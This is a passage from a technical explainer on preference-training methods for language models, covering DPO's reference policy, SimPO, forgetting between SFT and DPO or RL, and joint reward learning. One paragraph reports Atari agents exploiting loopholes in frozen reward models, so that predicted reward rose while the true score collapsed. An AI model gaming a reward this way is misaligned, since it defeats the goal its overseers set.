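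On TL;DR, VRPO again beat DPO in more than half of the comparisons, but by a smaller margin. Ye and colleagues attribute the smaller margin to the reference model, the same public SFT model as in the DRPO experiments, which differs from the models that wrote the summaries. They note that DPO also gained little over SFT on this dataset. Their explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in task, base model and instructions to the judge.

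A test on film reviews isolates the cause better. The average reward (maximum 1) was about 0.95 when both components were correct, between 0.8 and 0.95 when one was, and below 0.8 when neither was. The wrong auxiliary model in this test reversed every preference, so a correct reference offset a very large error.

DRPO did well on TL;DR with the same flawed reference. One possible reason is that DRPO uses the reference only for the weights and the penalty, while VRPO uses DPO's implied reward, which contains the reference in every term. Nobody has tested this directly.

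### What simpler changes do to the formula

Most developers who worry about the reference make simpler changes. The table shows the effects of four of these in the A and B example, with training run to the optimum each time. The variances are for the final log-odds, with 100 demonstrations and 40 comparisons.

| Method | Odds of A, reference 0.8 | Odds of A, reference 0.7 | Variance from demonstrations | Variance from comparisons |
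|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 12 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.133 |
| Weaker pull, β = 0.5 | 36 | 21 | 0.0625 | 0.533 |
| β = 1, reference updated once | 36 | 21 | 0.0625 | 0.533 |
| Outside reference with probability 0.9 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0.133 |
| No reference | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.133 |

Halving β does not change the reference error, so the odds still differ by a factor of 1.71. It doubles the reward term, so the error shifts the probabilities less, but it also quadruples the variance from the comparisons. It also changes the target policy, which now gives A 97% of the time instead of 92%.

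The experiments on β in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* show both effects. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The percentages are the share of held-out pairs in which the model assigned the higher probability to the preferred response.

| β | Mistral-7B, score | Mistral-7B, pairs ranked correctly | Tulu-2-7B, score | Tulu-2-7B, pairs ranked correctly |
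|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference model let the preference labels override that model more often, but beyond a certain point the answers got worse. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty also protects against errors in the reward, and a very weak penalty gives up that protection. At a penalty strength of 0.01, which worked best for Mistral-7B, Tulu-2-7B was already worse than its SFT version.

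### Updating or replacing the reference

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) updates the reference model as the policy trains. A hard update periodically copies the current policy into the reference. A soft update blends a fraction of the policy's weights into the reference at every step.

If each round of training ran to its optimum and the reference were then updated to the resulting model, K rounds would give log-odds of $\hat\alpha + K\hat r/\beta$, where $\hat\alpha$ is the SFT model's log-odds and $\hat r$ is the estimated reward difference. This is the same as dividing β by K. The SFT error remains, and reusing the same comparisons also multiplies their noise by K. Updating the reference therefore changes the target without correcting the first-stage error.

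Gorbatovski and colleagues updated the reference model to address a different problem. DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses and shifts that probability to responses not in the data. They suspect this is hard to reverse because the loss flattens as the model moves away from the reference, and that a new reference restores the curvature. In a toy problem, updating the reference reduced the probability of unseen responses.

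With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, they also compared answer quality at equal distances from the SFT model. The two versions of DPO were about equal near the SFT model, but ordinary DPO deteriorated earlier as the distance grew, and lowering β didn't match the best results from updating. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the result depends on the path training takes, which the formula doesn't account for.

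The benchmark gains look large, but some of the difference may come from the starting model. For Llama-3-8B after SFT on UltraChat, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 27.7 with hard updates and 27.3 with soft ones, against 18.2 for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO score from another paper, whose SFT model scored 6.2, while their own scored 8.5. In direct comparisons with DPO using Pythia models of three sizes, the updated versions won more often than they lost in 8 of 12 cases. Three of the four exceptions used soft updates.

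Replacing the reference with a stronger outside model is less common. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) observes that practitioners rarely ask which model would make the best reference. An outside reference avoids the sampling error in the developer's own demonstrations but introduces any difference between the outside model and the developer's experts. If the experts' true probability for A is 0.8, the reference log-odds estimated from 100 demonstrations have a standard error of 0.25. An outside reference is then more accurate on average only if its probability for A is between about 0.76 and 0.84. A reference at 0.9 may produce better answers, but choosing it means the developer is no longer trying to match the experts.

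The experiments that gave Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B stronger reference models measured benchmark scores, so they can't show whether a stronger reference reduces the error or provides a better target. Whether a reference suits the model being trained seems to depend on the two having similar architectures or pretraining data, though they don't need to use the same tokenizer.

### Training without a reference

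Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference from the loss altogether. SimPO defines the reward of a response as its average log-probability per token, times β, and requires the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by a margin γ:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_{w,j}|}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,j}\mid x_j)-\frac{\beta}{|y_{l,j}|}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,j}\mid x_j)-\gamma\right).$$

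Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Since α doesn't appear, neither the reference's errors nor anything it learned correctly can enter through the loss. With β = 1, no margin and one-token responses, the best policy in the A and B example has the judges' odds of 3 to 1, and the experts' 80 to 20 split has no influence on it. SimPO thus removes the first-stage term by changing the target.

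The margin also distorts the odds. With γ = 1, the same votes give odds of about 5.9 to 1, because the loss requires a larger gap than the votes support.

In practice, SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings that Meng and colleagues tried, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. They also removed the two special features one at a time:

| Method | Mistral-7B, own SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
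| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO without margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |

Without length normalisation, SimPO did worse than DPO and produced long, repetitive answers. Dropping the reference was therefore not enough to improve results, and most of SimPO's advantage depends on how it treats length. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* likewise found, in a more controlled comparison without such extra features, that a loss without a reference did not beat DPO with a well-chosen β.

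SimPO also still depends on SFT through the starting weights and, in the two settings with ready-made instruction models, through the responses those models wrote for the comparisons. The trained policy stayed fairly close to the SFT model although nothing in the loss requires it. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models to new training. They warn that without an explicit penalty, a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. A policy that stays close to the SFT model probably keeps many of that model's errors, and without a reference model in the loss, there is no longer a formula for how many.

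## How much of the first stage does the second stage undo?

When the preference loss contains no reference policy, as in SimPO, SFT affects preference training only through the starting weights. Each update follows only the gradient of the preference loss, so if a weight that stores something from the demonstrations also affects that loss, training changes it, even if this raises the SFT loss.

This kind of forgetting can happen even when the first stage learned exactly the right value, unlike the errors in the two-step formula, where the first stage learned a wrong value and the second passed it on. More demonstrations don't prevent forgetting, because it comes from the optimisation, not the sample.

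### The gap to the best compromise

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, judge a policy by $L_{\text{joint}}$, the weighted sum of the SFT and DPO losses in which λ is the weight on DPO. Their measure is the gap between the policy's weighted sum and the lowest one possible:

$$G_\lambda(\theta) = L_{\text{joint}}(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_{\text{joint}}(\theta').$$

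Two datasets can conflict so much that no policy fits both. Subtracting the minimum loss removes the unavoidable part, so the gap measures only the loss that better training could have avoided.

The table applies the measure to the A and B example, with β = 1, λ = 0.5 and a reference policy that favours A by 4 to 1. Each stage runs until its loss stops falling.

| Training | Final odds of A | SFT loss | DPO loss | Gap |
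|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 12 | 0.577 | 0.562 | 0.013 |
| DPO, then SFT | 4 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.041 |
| Both losses, equal weight | 7.9 | 0.532 | 0.580 | 0 |

If SFT comes last, it completely erases what the policy learned from the judges' 40 votes. The DPO loss is then 0.693, the same as for a policy identical to its reference. This happens because the SFT loss doesn't depend on where training started, so a flexible policy that minimises it ends at the experts' odds regardless of any earlier training.

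In the usual order, DPO preserves the effect of the demonstrations, because the reference policy stores the 4 to 1 odds and DPO multiplies them by 3. The SFT loss still rises from 0.500 to 0.577, but this happens because the model learns that judges prefer A, so calling it forgetting is an exaggeration.

The gap of 0.013 would remain however long training ran, even though 12 to 1 is the exact solution of the penalised objective. The joint optimum of 7.9 to 1 is a compromise between copying the experts and adjusting their odds for the judges. Which ratio is better depends on what the developer wants the model to do. Using the joint loss as the measure decides this in advance, because sequential training can at best match the joint optimum on that loss.

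The reference policy prevents less forgetting in practice than in this example. Fernando and colleagues argue that the penalty cannot prevent forgetting when demonstrations and comparisons cover different prompts. DPO compares the policy with its reference only on the responses in the preference data, so the policy's answers to other prompts can drift.

### A case where the gap never closes

Fernando and colleagues prove that for some datasets, sequential training leaves a gap that doesn't shrink however many steps both stages take. Their proof builds one such case. There is a comparison for one prompt and a demonstration for another, so no two labels contradict each other, but a single parameter θ controls the answers to both prompts. The losses are

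$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\big), \qquad L_{\text{SFT}} = \log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big).$$

The DPO loss falls as θ falls, and the SFT loss falls as θ rises. With equal weights, their sum is lowest at θ = −5. DPO runs first and lowers θ below −10. SFT then runs for the same number of steps and raises θ above zero, where the gap is more than 0.25. Further training widens the gap because θ keeps rising slowly, and at θ = 10 the gap is 2.4.

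This is an existence result, and it doesn't show how common such datasets are. Fernando and colleagues looked for conflicts in their own training data by matching similar prompts from the two datasets. Some matched prompts had very different responses, but most of the matched prompts had little in common beyond sentence structure, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

The proof also puts DPO before SFT, the reverse of most pipelines. The theorem is most relevant when someone fine-tunes a finished chat model on new demonstrations, because that follows the same order.

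The length of the second stage matters as much as the order. θ passes through −5 on its way from −10 to zero, so a developer who stopped SFT there would have no gap. In the A and B example, DPO likewise moves the odds from 4:1 to 12:1, passing through 7.9:1. With one parameter, the path between the two solutions has to cross the best compromise, but a path through billions of parameters can miss it. Stopping early may still bring the policy closer.

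### Alternating between the losses

The obvious remedy is to minimise the weighted sum directly. Fernando and colleagues call this Mix and consider it computationally demanding, because every step has to process both kinds of data and keep the intermediate results for both losses in memory. They propose two less demanding algorithms.

ALRIGHT picks one loss at random for each step: the DPO loss with probability λ, and the SFT loss otherwise. At λ = 0.75, about three steps in four use comparisons. Averaged over the random choice, the update equals the one for the weighted sum, so ALRIGHT is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the joint loss with some extra noise. Fernando and colleagues prove that its expected gap after T steps is at most of the order

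$$\frac{\log T}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Up to a constant, that is 0.09 after 10,000 steps and 0.014 after a million. The proof assumes a policy with fixed features and adjustable weights on them, which makes both losses convex, or bowl-shaped. The losses aren't convex for a full neural network.

MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is above its own best value, multiplies the DPO excess by λ and the SFT excess by 1 − λ, and updates the model on whichever loss has the larger result. The developer first has to estimate the two best values with separate training runs, but can reuse them for every λ. To save memory, Fernando and colleagues compared the losses only once every ten steps. When they compared them once every thousand steps, training swung back and forth between the two objectives.

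The paper doesn't prove that MAXRIGHT converges. MAXRIGHT also has a slightly different target, because it balances the two excesses instead of minimising their sum. In the A and B example with λ = 0.5, it would settle at odds of about 7.3 to 1 instead of 7.9 to 1.

### Results with Llama 3

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B, with 24,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4 and 6,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH dialogue data. The sequential runs started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and split four passes over the data between the two stages. GPT-4-Turbo judged the models' answers against the preferred answers in the HH test set. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

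| Method | Win rate, mostly SFT | Win rate, equal | Win rate, mostly DPO | MMLU, mostly SFT | MMLU, equal | MMLU, mostly DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.19 | 65.62 | 59.38 | 73.18 | 72.80 | 72.68 |
| Mix | 81.88 | 84.22 | 88.42 | 73.45 | 73.40 | 72.29 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.28 | 85.78 | 87.34 | 74.66 | 72.65 | 75.50 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.56 | 86.09 | 83.75 | 72.35 | 73.42 | 74.24 |

"Mostly SFT" means three passes of SFT and one of DPO for sequential training, and λ = 0.25 for the other methods. "Mostly DPO" means one pass of SFT and three of DPO for sequential training, and λ = 0.75 for the other methods.

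The joint methods won 82% to 88% of comparisons, while sequential training won 57% to 66%. The methods barely differ on MMLU. Fernando and colleagues write that ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT consistently beat the baselines on that benchmark, but each scored below sequential training in one of the three settings.

The reported win rates have no error bars. Nearly all of them are multiples of 1/640, which suggests 320 test prompts with ties counted as half a win. Each rate would then have a standard error of two to three percentage points. The lead over sequential training is much too large to come from the choice of prompts, but most of the differences among the joint methods could be due to chance. It is unknown how much the results would vary between training runs.

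The low win rates of the sequential runs probably reflect a loss of what SFT had taught. DPO came last in those runs, so its effect should have been intact. In tests with the smaller Pythia-1B in the same order, sequential training reached a better DPO loss than the alternating methods but a worse SFT loss. Sample answers also suggest forgetting. Asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequentially trained model began "Lures for fish. And stuff." The joint models wrote orderly inventories in the style of GPT-4, the source of the demonstrations. The forgetting looks real, but a GPT-4 model also judged the answers, and another judge might have produced quite different win rates.

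The conditions also favoured the joint methods. Joint runs stopped once they reached a preset standard on both losses, whereas sequential runs always used their full budget. No sequential run used early stopping or a larger β, either of which would have kept the policy closer to the SFT model. Joint training also still relied on SFT, since its reference policy came from four passes of SFT on the same demonstrations.

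The case for alternating over plain mixing is stronger. Mix took up to 58% longer than sequential training with Llama and up to 53% longer with Pythia. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT performed about as well as Mix and took little or no extra time, apart from MAXRIGHT's preliminary runs. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss is a form of Mix in which the winning responses often serve as the demonstrations.

### Reinforcement learning before or after SFT

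Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, argue that the second stage does damage in either order. Suppose SFT has matched the distribution of the demonstrations exactly, and reinforcement learning then reaches the optimum of the penalised objective. They prove that the SFT loss for a prompt rises by

$$C(\beta) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta},$$

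where both averages are over the demonstrated responses. The rise is never negative, and it is zero only if those responses all have the same reward. In the A and B example it is log 2.6 − 0.8 log 3, or 0.077, which is the increase from 0.500 to 0.577 in the first table.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the policy matches the demonstrations exactly. Such a policy minimizes the SFT loss, so any change to it must raise the loss. Real SFT doesn't fit the demonstrations this well, so the second stage can improve the fit. If SFT had learned a probability of 0.7 for A instead of 0.8, DPO would raise it to 0.875, and the SFT loss would fall slightly, from 0.526 to 0.523.

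For the opposite order, Niu and colleagues assume that reinforcement learning has reached a peak of the reward, where any change of a given size lowers the reward by at least a fixed amount. Under this assumption, later SFT lowers the reward. Without it, they prove only an upper limit on how much SFT could raise the reward.

Their experiments trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the SFT loss jumped and eventually exceeded that of the untrained base model. The model's judgements may not have worsened, because the loss also depends on the exact wording of the answers, and this experiment tracked only the loss. When SFT followed reinforcement learning, it reduced accuracy to about 67%, two percentage points below the base model.

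Niu and colleagues show that one objective affects the other's score, but a joint run would have to deal with that too, and they trained no joint model for comparison. Their results are therefore not enough to support their conclusion that developers should treat the two stages as a single joint optimisation problem.

### How far each stage moves the weights

Forgetting may depend on how much the later stage changes the model. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning at the same learning rate and with the same amount of data. SFT moved the weights much further than reinforcement learning did in every layer.

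Much of the change SFT made to the weights was unnecessary. Yuan and colleagues undid the changes to a random share of the weights after training and measured average accuracy on six reasoning tests. Undoing half of the changes cut accuracy from 35.5% to 29.9% after reinforcement learning, but only from 29.3% to 28.4% after SFT. Undoing a tenth of the SFT changes raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

They infer that SFT after reinforcement learning overwrites what the model has just learned, whereas reinforcement learning after SFT leaves most of the earlier changes in place. They present the overwriting as a hypothesis and add that reinforcement learning would overwrite SFT instead if it made the larger updates. Their training method alternates the two stages and, during SFT, freezes the weights that reinforcement learning changed most.

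*GRRR* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning, with SFT accounting for most of the total change in every case. The reinforcement learning update was nearly orthogonal to the SFT update, so it did little to continue or reverse it. This fits the view that the usual order does limited damage.

Distance from the base model is only a rough guide to forgetting, though. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model kept more of an earlier task after reinforcement learning than after SFT, although reinforcement learning had moved its output probabilities further from the base model's. Retention fell with every pass of SFT, while under reinforcement learning it dropped at first and then recovered. When the model had learned only a little of the new task, the two methods preserved the old one about equally well.

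The source of the demonstrations matters too. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model than in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen model's own answers were already closer to the demonstrations, so SFT changed it less. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the Qwen model did better after SFT than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

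### Forgetting across whole pipelines

Most of these experiments used small models or deliberately simple pairs of tasks. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. Most of the models were public and widely used. They compared each model with the checkpoint its training started from.

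They counted forgetting question by question, because an average can hide it. If a model loses 10% of its correct answers and gains as many new ones, its accuracy stays the same. Forgetting is the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after it. On multiple-choice tests, some of these are lucky guesses that later failed, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the number expected by chance. With k options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, that share is

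$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}).$$

For four options and a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, this gives 2% of all questions.

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models forgot less. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, and improved performance in mathematics. Training a base model for reasoning produced a similar pattern with larger gains. SFT and reinforcement learning had such similar effects that Harmon and colleagues grouped them together. They rate the roughly two-point effect that Fernando and colleagues found on MMLU as low.

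The worst cases came from narrow training data. Models trained heavily on programming problems forgot a lot and gained little elsewhere. Part of this was a change in how the models answered rather than a loss of knowledge. Some no longer answered with the letter of an option, or put the answer inside program code, where the scoring missed it.

Harmon and colleagues measured what post-training does to knowledge from pretraining, so their results don't show how much of SFT survives DPO. In the Llama experiment, MMLU scores hardly changed even though the style of the answers changed completely. Knowledge tests would miss most of that kind of forgetting.

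### Two preference stages in a row

Developers also train on one set of preferences and later on another. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, did this with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using four datasets with two objectives each and trying both orders. The model from the first stage became the reference model for the second. They evaluated each objective by what they call the reward margin, which is β times the amount by which training had widened the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses, relative to the original model.

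On HH, training for harmlessness first gave a harmlessness margin of 0.925, which later training for helpfulness reduced to 0.707. When helpfulness came first, its margin fell from 0.731 to 0.228 after the second stage. On UltraFeedback, where the objectives were following instructions and honesty, the second stage increased the margin on the first objective in both orders.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) give a theory that explains this mixture in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*. They prove that if every stage reaches its exact optimum, with the previous policy as its reference, each dataset adds a fixed amount to the log-odds between any two responses. That amount doesn't depend on earlier stages, so the order of the stages makes no difference. This follows from the DPO formula, in which the comparisons determine only how far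 the policy moves from the reference.

If this held for the models that Bhandari and colleagues trained, the final margin on an objective would equal the margin after training on that objective alone plus the margin after training on the other objective alone. Their first-stage results include both margins.

| Dataset and objective | Sum of the separate effects | Final margin, objective trained first | Final margin, objective trained second |
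|---|---|---|---|
| HH, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HH, helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| UltraFeedback, instructions | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

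The sums are surprisingly accurate, with 13 of the 16 final margins within 15% of them. Training for harmlessness reduced the HH model's helpfulness margin by 0.503, and reduced it by 0.508 when the model had never had a helpfulness stage, so overwriting the first stage caused no additional loss. Coherence is the main exception. Training for verbosity barely affected it alone, but reduced it by 0.205 when it came second.

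The theorem may not explain the pattern, because real training doesn't reach the exact optimum. Each stage was a single pass over the data, and small updates to a network add up in roughly the same way.

Average margins also hide changes in individual pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.622 to 1.230 after training for harmlessness, but the share of pairs on which the model had improved over the original model fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Large gains on a minority of pairs had raised the average.

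Bhandari and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage and found them almost orthogonal on every dataset, including those where the first objective got worse. They take this as evidence that the objectives do not directly oppose each other. The evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because they measured gradients only for the small add-on matrices that they trained in place of the full weights, and a slight opposition can add up over hundreds of steps.

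They trained no model on both objectives at once. Pooling the data would not remove a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and it generally has a different solution from sequential training. Suppose two groups of judges each prefer A to B by 3 to 1, and the reference odds are 4 to 1. With β = 1, DPO on one group's votes and then the other's gives odds of 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 to 1. DPO on the pooled votes, which still favour A by 3 to 1, gives 12 to 1. Both policies rank A above B, so a test that checks only the ranking would not distinguish them. If the two groups judged different prompts and the policy is flexible enough, pooled and sequential training have the same solution.

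## What is gained by learning one reward from both kinds of data?

The usual pipeline uses demonstrations to train the policy and comparisons to train the reward model. Methods such as AIHF instead learn a single reward from both kinds of data and derive the policy from it.

Suppose that people choose a response with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. An expert who can write anything then produces y with probability

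$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

When a judge chooses between only two options, the sum in the same formula has two terms, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model with all rewards divided by β. Zeng and colleagues take both formulas from the study of discrete choice, which economists developed to explain choices such as how to travel. In this model, removing some options never changes the odds between the others. An expert who would write A four times as often as B would therefore, as a judge, pick A over B in four comparisons out of five. Most of the theory below depends on that assumption.

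### Precedents in games and robotics

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. Each agent first imitated recorded human games. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted to comparisons between clips of less than two seconds. In some runs they also trained the reward model on the demonstrations, by pairing clips of human play with clips of the agent's early play and labelling the human clip as preferred.

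With about 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They helped most in games where random exploration almost never finds a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In most runs, though, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons in place of a person.

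In some of the same experiments, the two kinds of data did not fit one reward. In Enduro, a racing game, the human expert played worse than the trained agents, and adding demonstrations lowered the final score. In Breakout, the human player never used the best trick, tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, so labelling clips of human play as winners did harm. In Montezuma's Revenge, human judges penalised the character's death, which does not lower the game score.

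Ibarz and colleagues also trained new agents against finished reward models that were no longer updated. In three games the agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. When judges kept labelling the agent's latest play, loopholes did not last, because the judges soon saw the exploits in the clips and preferred the other clips.

In robotics, data are scarcer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a movement. A few demonstrations set a prior distribution over the weights ω:

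$$b_0(\omega)\;\propto\; P(\omega)\,\exp\!\Big(\kappa\;\omega\cdot\textstyle\sum_i \Phi(\xi_i)\Big),$$

where Φ(ξ) lists the features of a demonstrated movement ξ and κ expresses how reliable the demonstrator is. The robot then shows people pairs of movements, asks which they prefer, and updates the distribution after every answer.

This procedure collects the data in sequence but estimates the reward jointly. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of all the data, so for a given set of answers the final distribution doesn't depend on the order. The prior also includes its own uncertainty, so a few answers can overrule it if it comes from only three demonstrations. A reference policy in DPO, by contrast, has the same influence whether it comes from a hundred demonstrations or a hundred thousand.

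The order of demonstrations and questions does matter for choosing the questions. Bıyık and colleagues argue that a robot learns at least as much if it sees the demonstrations first, because it can then choose questions about what is still unclear. The argument is sound for a single question but less secure for a series, because the robot picks one question at a time, and the best next question isn't always part of the best series.

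In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan (2019) found in simulations that an earlier version of the method was significantly more efficient than a standard comparison-only method. Bıyık and colleagues report a similar advantage over learning from one kind of data alone and over using the two kinds in other orders, based on simulations and two user studies with a robot arm.

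### How AIHF trains a reward and a policy together

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, brought the idea to language models with AIHF. Their objective has two levels. The upper level looks for reward parameters φ that make both datasets probable:

$$\max_{\phi}\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{dem}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{comp}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

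The averages run over the demonstrations and the comparisons. The lower level requires the policy to be the best one for that reward, given the usual penalty for leaving a starting policy π₀:

$$\pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Li and colleagues put a single weight on the demonstration term, which gives the same objective up to scale. At λ = 1, the demonstrations drop out and the two levels separate, leaving the ordinary pipeline of a reward model followed by reinforcement learning. At λ = 0, the objective reduces to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations alone.

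The comparison term is easy to optimise. The demonstration term looks much harder, because φ affects it only through the best policy, and finding that policy normally takes a full run of reinforcement learning. The exact solution of the penalised objective helps here. It gives

$$\log\pi_\phi(y)=\log\pi_0(y)+\frac{r_\phi(y)}{\beta}-\log\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r_\phi(y')/\beta}.$$

The last sum is intractable for a language model, but its derivative is much simpler. Differentiating the logarithm weights each response by its probability under $\pi_\phi$, so the whole gradient becomes

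$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y')\big]\Big).$$

A step along this gradient raises the reward of the demonstrated response and lowers the reward of responses the current policy writes. One sample from the policy is enough for a noisy estimate of the gradient. If the experts write A 80% of the time and the policy writes it 70% of the time, the reward of A rises relative to B. Once the policy also writes A 80% of the time, the increases and decreases cancel on average, and the demonstrations stop changing the reward.

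Each round of the algorithm first improves the policy under the current reward, for example with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. It then draws a demonstration, a response from the improved policy and a human comparison, and uses all three to make one small update to the reward. Because the reward changes slowly, the policy can keep up with it without reaching its optimum in any round.

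Li and colleagues prove that this works under idealised conditions. Over K rounds with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, the largest difference in log-probability between the actual policy and the best policy for the current reward averages at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{K}$. The same bound holds for the average squared gradient of the upper-level objective, so making either quantity ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds. A small gradient may mean only that training has reached a local optimum. The proof also assumes exact policy updates over a finite set of situations, which PPO on a language model only approximates.

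### Adding rewards or averaging probabilities

To explain why AIHF should do better, Li and colleagues compare the two approaches on a fixed list of possible responses, with a uniform starting policy. SFT then matches the frequencies in the demonstrations, which amounts to an implicit reward $\hat r_D$. The comparisons give a second estimate, $\hat r_P$. The sequential policy is proportional to

$$\exp\!\big((\hat r_D+\hat r_P)/\beta\big),$$

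so it follows the sum of the two rewards. The joint fit has only one reward to estimate. With two responses and every observation counted equally, it gives A the probability

$$\frac{\text{demonstrations of A}+\text{wins of A}}{m+n}=\frac{80+30}{100+40}=0.786.$$

This is an average of the experts' 0.80 and the judges' 0.75, weighted by the size of each dataset. The sequential policy gives A a probability of 0.923, as calculated earlier. The table also shows two other possible outcomes of the 40 comparisons.

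| Comparisons won by A | Sequential policy | Joint policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 36 of 40 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

The two policies use votes differently. In the middle row, the judges favour A by 3 to 1, but the joint policy gives A a lower probability than the demonstrations alone would. If experts and judges follow one reward, a vote share of 75% suggests that experts also write A about 75% of the time, so the 80% from the demonstrations was slightly too high. The sequential pipeline instead raises A's probability whenever a majority of judges favours A.

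With more than two responses, the joint probability of y satisfies

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\text{demonstrations of }y+\text{wins of }y}{m+\sum_{y'}n_{yy'}/\big(\pi(y)+\pi(y')\big)},$$

where $n_{yy'}$ is the number of comparisons between y and y′. Li and colleagues describe this too as a weighted average of the two separately estimated policies. That is exact for two responses but only approximate for more, because the weights depend on the policy itself.

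Their numerical examples favour the joint fit. In one, two responses have equal rewards, 100 demonstrations split 50 to 50, and ten comparisons happen to split 6 to 4. The true probability of the first response is 0.50, but the sequential policy gives it 0.60 and the joint policy 0.51. The ten comparisons determine the sequential result, although they are much weaker evidence than the 100 demonstrations. Over repeated samples, the standard error is about 0.17 for the sequential policy and 0.05 for the joint one.

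Both policies have the same target in the special case of equal rewards, because the true log-odds are zero and counting them twice changes nothing. Suppose instead that experts and judges both favour A with probability 0.8. With unlimited data, the joint policy converges to 0.80, while the sequential policy converges to odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The sequential policy's target is sharper because it counts the same reward twice, and its estimate is also noisier.

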